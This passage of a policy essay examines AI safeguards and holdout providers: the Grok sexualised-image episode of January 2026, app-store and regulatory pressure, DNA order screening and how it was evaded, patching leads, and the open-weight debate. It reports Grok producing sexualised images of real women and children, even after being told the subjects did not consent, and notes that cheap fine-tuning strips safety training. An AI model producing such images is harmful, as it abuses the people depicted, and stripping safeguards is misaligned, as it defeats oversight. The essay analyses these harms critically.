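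The assignments focus on how models behave and whether OpenAI notices. As ITPro describes them, none checks whether the company closes accounts after a competitor's warning or applies its usage limits to every customer. To test such collective safeguards, an evaluator would need a random sample of the warnings OpenAI received, with the date of each and a record of how the company responded.

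## Protecting against those who stay outside

Audits and penalties apply only to members. A provider that never joined has not given anyone the right to inspect it, so organisers need other ways to limit the damage.

| Response | When it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure through a party the holdout depends on | The holdout can't easily replace that party, and the party is willing to act | An app store rejects an update |
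| Protection where the harm would occur | Misuse has to pass a point that defenders control, whichever model produced it | A DNA seller checks its orders |
| Using the time before outsiders catch up | Defenders can finish their repairs before everybody has a comparable model | A hospital patches its systems |

### Grok's sexualised images in January 2026

xAI (now SpaceXAI) makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. In late 2025 anyone on X could ask Grok's public account to alter a photo, and the account posted the result publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that requests surged from 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then asked the chatbot to undress women and children in real photos. Grok posted more than 4.4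 million images in nine days, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine.

The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, each estimated how many were sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the CCDH estimate, and AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives a third set of figures.

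| Analysis | Images examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | One AI model looked for women and another for sexual content, and reporters checked a selection | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | A random 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted count of sexual positions, underwear, swimwear and sexually suggestive fluids | 65% were sexualised, or 3 million of 4.6 million |
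| AI Forensics | Over 20,000, published on 5 January | Count of people in minimal attire, with a Google model judging ages | 53% showed such people, 81% of them women |

The results are more consistent than they seem. AI Forensics' two percentages imply that about 43% of images showed women in minimal attire, close to the newspaper's 41%. CCDH also counted men and children. According to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, it did not assess whether people had consented to the edits, so its estimate of three million is not a count of victims.

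CCDH based its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children on 101 images in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes the total as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This is a stronger claim than the sample supports, both because the total could be below 23,000 and because CCDH's definition of sexualised images included swimwear.

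### What xAI changed and what tests found

On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's public account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. But Republic World's *Democratic US Senators Demand Apple, Google Take X and Grok Off App* (2026) reported that people could still make sexualised images in the Grok tab on X and post them, or use the separate Grok app without a subscription. The following week, X said the account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. After that, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

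Accounts of the separate app differ. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, says xAI also blocked images of real people in revealing clothing on the app at about this time. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a think tank's mid-January analysis, which found that an overwhelming majority of the user-generated content examined showed nudity or sexual activity.

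For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested Grok after X announced new limits. They told it that the people in the photos did not consent. TechStory reports that Grok produced 45 sexualised images from 55 requests in the first batch, including 17 after the reporters said they would use the image to degrade the person. A second batch produced 29 from 43. The fall from 82% to 67% is small enough to be chance, so it is weak evidence of improvement.

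Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined every time reporters gave them the same or nearly the same prompts as Grok. The reporters did not ask for full nudity, so the tests compare the services only on milder requests.

### Regulators and app stores

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. According to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026), Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue if it finds a breach. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make payment providers and advertisers withdraw, or to make internet providers block the site.

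These powers are strong but slow. In October 2026 Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken the law. Ofcom also could not investigate how the separate Grok service created images, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. It nevertheless persuaded SpaceXAI to stop UK users from generating or viewing pornographic images on that service.

The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reported that the European Commission had ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission's own investigation was still open in December. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its service every year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. By reading its duty narrowly, X in effect opted out, much as a member of a collective safeguard does when it applies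 the safeguard to only some of its traffic.

Apple could act faster. On 9 January, three US senators publicly asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores. Apple acted privately, as a letter obtained by NBC News later revealed. MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Apple said that X had largely fixed its violations but Grok had not. Apple rejected Grok's update and warned that it might remove the app. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple approved a second submission.

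The threat therefore led to some changes within weeks, while Ofcom was still gathering evidence. But Apple set the standard privately, and outsiders can't tell what it required. App stores also have mixed motives because they earn money from the apps they would have to remove. In July, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reported that the two companies had received cease-and-desist letters over 13 "nudify" apps, which create fake nude images of real people. In December, *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) cited a *Wired* investigation into a network of more than 400 apps that could be used to make sexual deepfakes. Sherman campaigns against such apps, and some apps in the network may have other purposes.

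A legal duty could make app stores more willing to act. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that on the same day the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading.

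Many nudify services don't need an app store. On the day the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudify websites in the EU were still accessible, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the Act. These websites still need payment providers, search engines and internet providers, so pressure on those suppliers may achieve more. A site can replace any of them, but finding a new payment provider is harder for a small site than finding a new site is for a user.

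### What one weak provider can do

ChatGPT and Gemini would have refused, but that did not protect the woman in the photo because another service agreed. For her, the services' combined safeguards were only as strong as the weakest one.

The number of images, however, depended heavily on how easy Grok was to use. Tools for undressing people in photos existed before, but users had to look for them. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, though the numbers aren't directly comparable because a video takes more work than an image. Grok was free and built into a large social network, and it showed each result to other users, who could copy the idea.

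The drop after X began to charge suggests that many users were casual and unwilling to pay for the images. Some may have moved to the free app, where nobody outside the company could count the images. Even so, the charge appears to have prevented more harm than stricter refusals at the other companies could have. Organisers should look first at permissive providers with a large audience, even if technically similar tools are available elsewhere.

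Little internal effort seems to have gone into preventing the misuse. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

### Cloud hosts and model-hosting sites

Apple can't block an open-weight model by rejecting an app, because people can run the model without one. Sites that distribute models and companies that rent out computers to run them still have some influence.

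A distribution site can remove files that serve mainly to cause harm, such as an add-on that makes an image generator imitate one real person. Newcomers then have more trouble finding them. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned content that depicts real people. *404 Media* called the ban a major blow to the makers of non-consensual AI pornography, in an article cited by *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images.

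People who already have copies are much harder to reach. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied a board on the forum 4chan where some users request sexual images of real people and others make them. It links the growing threat of such images to image and video models such as Stable Diffusion and Wan. On a board like this, one person with the right files can make images for hundreds of people who have never downloaded a model, even after the files are removed from Civitai.

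Distribution sites can't examine everything they host. Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 333,000 hours, so a site has to rely on automated scans and reports from the public. Licence terms help little. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

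Cloud hosts can put similar pressure on users of the largest open-weight models, which need more computing power than most people own. These models also come closest to the best closed ones. Smaller models can run on an ordinary computer with free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, so their users don't need a host.

Some hosts also opt out. If strict hosts turn a customer away, a host in another country may rent them the same kind of hardware without asking questions.

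### Checks at the point of harm

A defender can often stop harm without knowing which model helped cause it. A bank that delays large transfers to new recipients makes fake bank messages less profitable, whether the fraudster used ChatGPT, a downloaded model or no AI. Social networks can also stop a sexual deepfake from spreading without knowing where it came from. Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies in September 2026 that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to do this.

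DNA synthesis screening applies the same idea to biological weapons. Laboratories order custom-made DNA online from companies by submitting a sequence of letters. Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus may get advice from an AI model, but still needs the physical DNA. Screening these orders has become more important as models have improved. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

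Screening usually involves these steps:

1. The seller's software compares the order with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins.
2. If there is a match, an expert checks whether the sequence is actually dangerous or only resembles a harmless relative.
3. The seller checks the customer's identity and institution, and asks about the purpose of a sensitive order.
4. It fills or refuses the order, keeps a record, and alerts the authorities if it suspects a crime.

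The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry association, has a common protocol of this kind. It says its members represent about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. Because that figure measures capacity, the share of dangerous orders the protocol covers could be much lower.

Membership also does not guarantee that screening works. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024), in *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening*, ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 sellers. They disguised the orders with simple methods, such as dividing the sequence and attaching harmless DNA. Thirty-six of the 38 sellers sent the fragments. A recipient would still have needed considerable skill to make a virus from them, but the sellers' screening had failed.

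AI can also weaken screening. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues used AI design tools to rewrite 72 dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar but the proteins might still work. Existing screening software missed many of them. After an update, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers tested the proteins only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the remaining 3% would have been harmful.

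Legal duties to screen DNA orders were still weak at the end of 2025. A US framework from 2024 would have required researchers with federal funding to buy only from sellers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. The UK had voluntary guidance. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, which still needed approval from the European Parliament and member states. Anyone who relies on screening would need to check whether these rules have changed since, including in countries from which a customer could import DNA.

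A second barrier can still stop some attempts when someone avoids the first. Suppose AI providers' safeguards let 60% of attempts through and DNA sellers' screening lets 30% through. If the two are independent, 18% get past both. If someone switches to an open-weight model without safeguards, 30% of their attempts get through, compared with 100% if there were no screening either.

DNA screening also has holdouts. It is a weakest-link safeguard against a buyer who knows which sellers don't screen, so 80% coverage gives little protection against that buyer. A buyer can also split an order among several sellers so that each part looks harmless, and the sellers can detect this only by comparing orders. Laboratories may also own machines that make short pieces of DNA, so they don't need to order those from a seller. Still, there are far fewer DNA sellers than copies of open-weight models. Governments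 can find the sellers, test them with disguised orders and stop public money from going to those that fail.

### Using the time before outsiders catch up

According to the adaptation argument, restricting a new capability is worthwhile even if outsiders later match it, as long as defenders use the delay to make the capability less dangerous. How much defenders can do depends on how fast outsiders catch up.

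Suppose a new model can find weaknesses in 900 hospital systems. Defenders get it first and patch ten systems a day, so they need 90 days. If outsiders get a comparable model after 120 days, defenders will have finished patching 30 days earlier. If outsiders get one after only 60 days, 300 systems are still vulnerable, and the last of them stays exposed for another 30 days.

Counting system-days, in which one vulnerable system is exposed for one day, gives a fuller picture.

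| | Lead of 120 days | Lead of 60 days | No lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable systems when outsiders catch up | 0 | 300 | 900 |
| Exposure in system-days | 0 | 4,500 | 40,500 |
| Vulnerable systems if patching starts 45 days late | 150 | 750 | 900 |
| Exposure in system-days if patching starts 45 days late | 1,125 | 28,125 | 81,000 |

If patching takes T days at a steady pace and starts at once, a lead of L days (with L no longer than T) leaves

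(1 − L/T)²

of the exposure that there would have been without a lead. For 60 and 90 days this is one ninth. A lead that is too short to finish the work can therefore still prevent most of the exposure. This depends on a prompt start. After a 45-day delay, the same 60-day lead prevents only about two thirds of it.

Real defenders tend to patch the easy systems first, so they don't work at a steady pace, and some hospitals have old equipment that nobody can update. If 90 of the 900 systems never receive a patch, a longer lead only postpones the danger for them. An attacker who can search for vulnerable systems will find these, so their operators need another defence, such as disconnecting the systems from the internet.

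Defenders can also lose their lead early, because a model such as GLM-5.3 can turn a published patch into an attack. They should therefore prepare patches for many systems before publishing the first one.

Some harms don't depend on a weakness that defenders could fix during a restriction. Restricting an image generator for four months, for example, does not make people's photos any safer once the restriction ends. For biological threats, better DNA screening might take months, but a new vaccine and the factories to produce it can take much longer. Before organisers justify a restriction by the time it gives defenders, they should be able to say what will be fixed, who will do it and how long it should take.

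### The dispute over open-weight models

Open-weight models limit how effective any safeguard that works by refusing access can be, because a banned group can switch to a downloaded model. Supporters of restriction conclude that developers should keep the most dangerous models closed.

Because a developer can't recall a released model, Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which developers publish more capable models only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Safeguards inside the model are easy to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), which argues against relying on restriction alone, cites research in which ten training examples compromised a model's safety training for less than $0.20.

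Gomes points out that this attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, because OpenAI let customers train it further. Keeping a model closed therefore doesn't remove the weakness. But OpenAI can inspect customers' training data or stop offering further training, while the developer of a downloaded model can do neither.

The first argument against restricting open-weight models is that it would concentrate control over AI. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's performance in large AI computing clusters and China about 15%. Only 30 countries host public cloud regions with the chips that advanced AI needs. Most countries can't train a leading model, but they can adapt one that someone else has published. Without open-weight models, they would depend on a few foreign companies, which could raise prices, withdraw access or receive orders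 from their own governments.

Outsiders would also find it harder to scrutinise models. Researchers can examine a downloaded model's internal workings and repeat a test on the same version, while the provider of a closed model can change it or block their accounts. Publishing the weights doesn't make a model fully transparent, since most developers don't release their training data. Open weights also help defenders. A small security firm that fails a provider's checks can use an open-weight model to test its clients' systems, and a hospital can analyse its patients' records without sending them to another company.

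Gomes also argues that restriction would push use into places where nobody can monitor it. The evidence for this is indirect. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, and 69% of organisations in a Gartner survey knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions, but not what would happen if developers stopped publishing their most capable models.

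Gomes would rather build controls into the hardware, with chips that can prove what kind of work they are doing. This could cover open-weight models running on large clusters, because it doesn't depend on keeping the weights secret. But it would not cover chips already in use, it raises concerns about surveillance, and it would need cooperation from chip makers in several countries.

Much of the dispute is about whether a restriction would hold. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous. Tiered release is therefore itself a weakest-link safeguard. A developer's decision to keep its weights private matters a great deal if no one else can build a model with the same capability. But if five developers can and one of them publishes, the other four have given up the benefits of openness and achieved only a delay.

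A general ban on publishing weights is not justified, because for most models the delay is too short and the benefits of publication are too large. The argument for withholding weights is strongest for a few capabilities that could cause mass casualties and have no quick repair. Where a repair exists, a developer can give defenders access first and publish the weights later. In the hospital example, a 90-day gap would cover the whole repair period if no competitor published a comparable model sooner.
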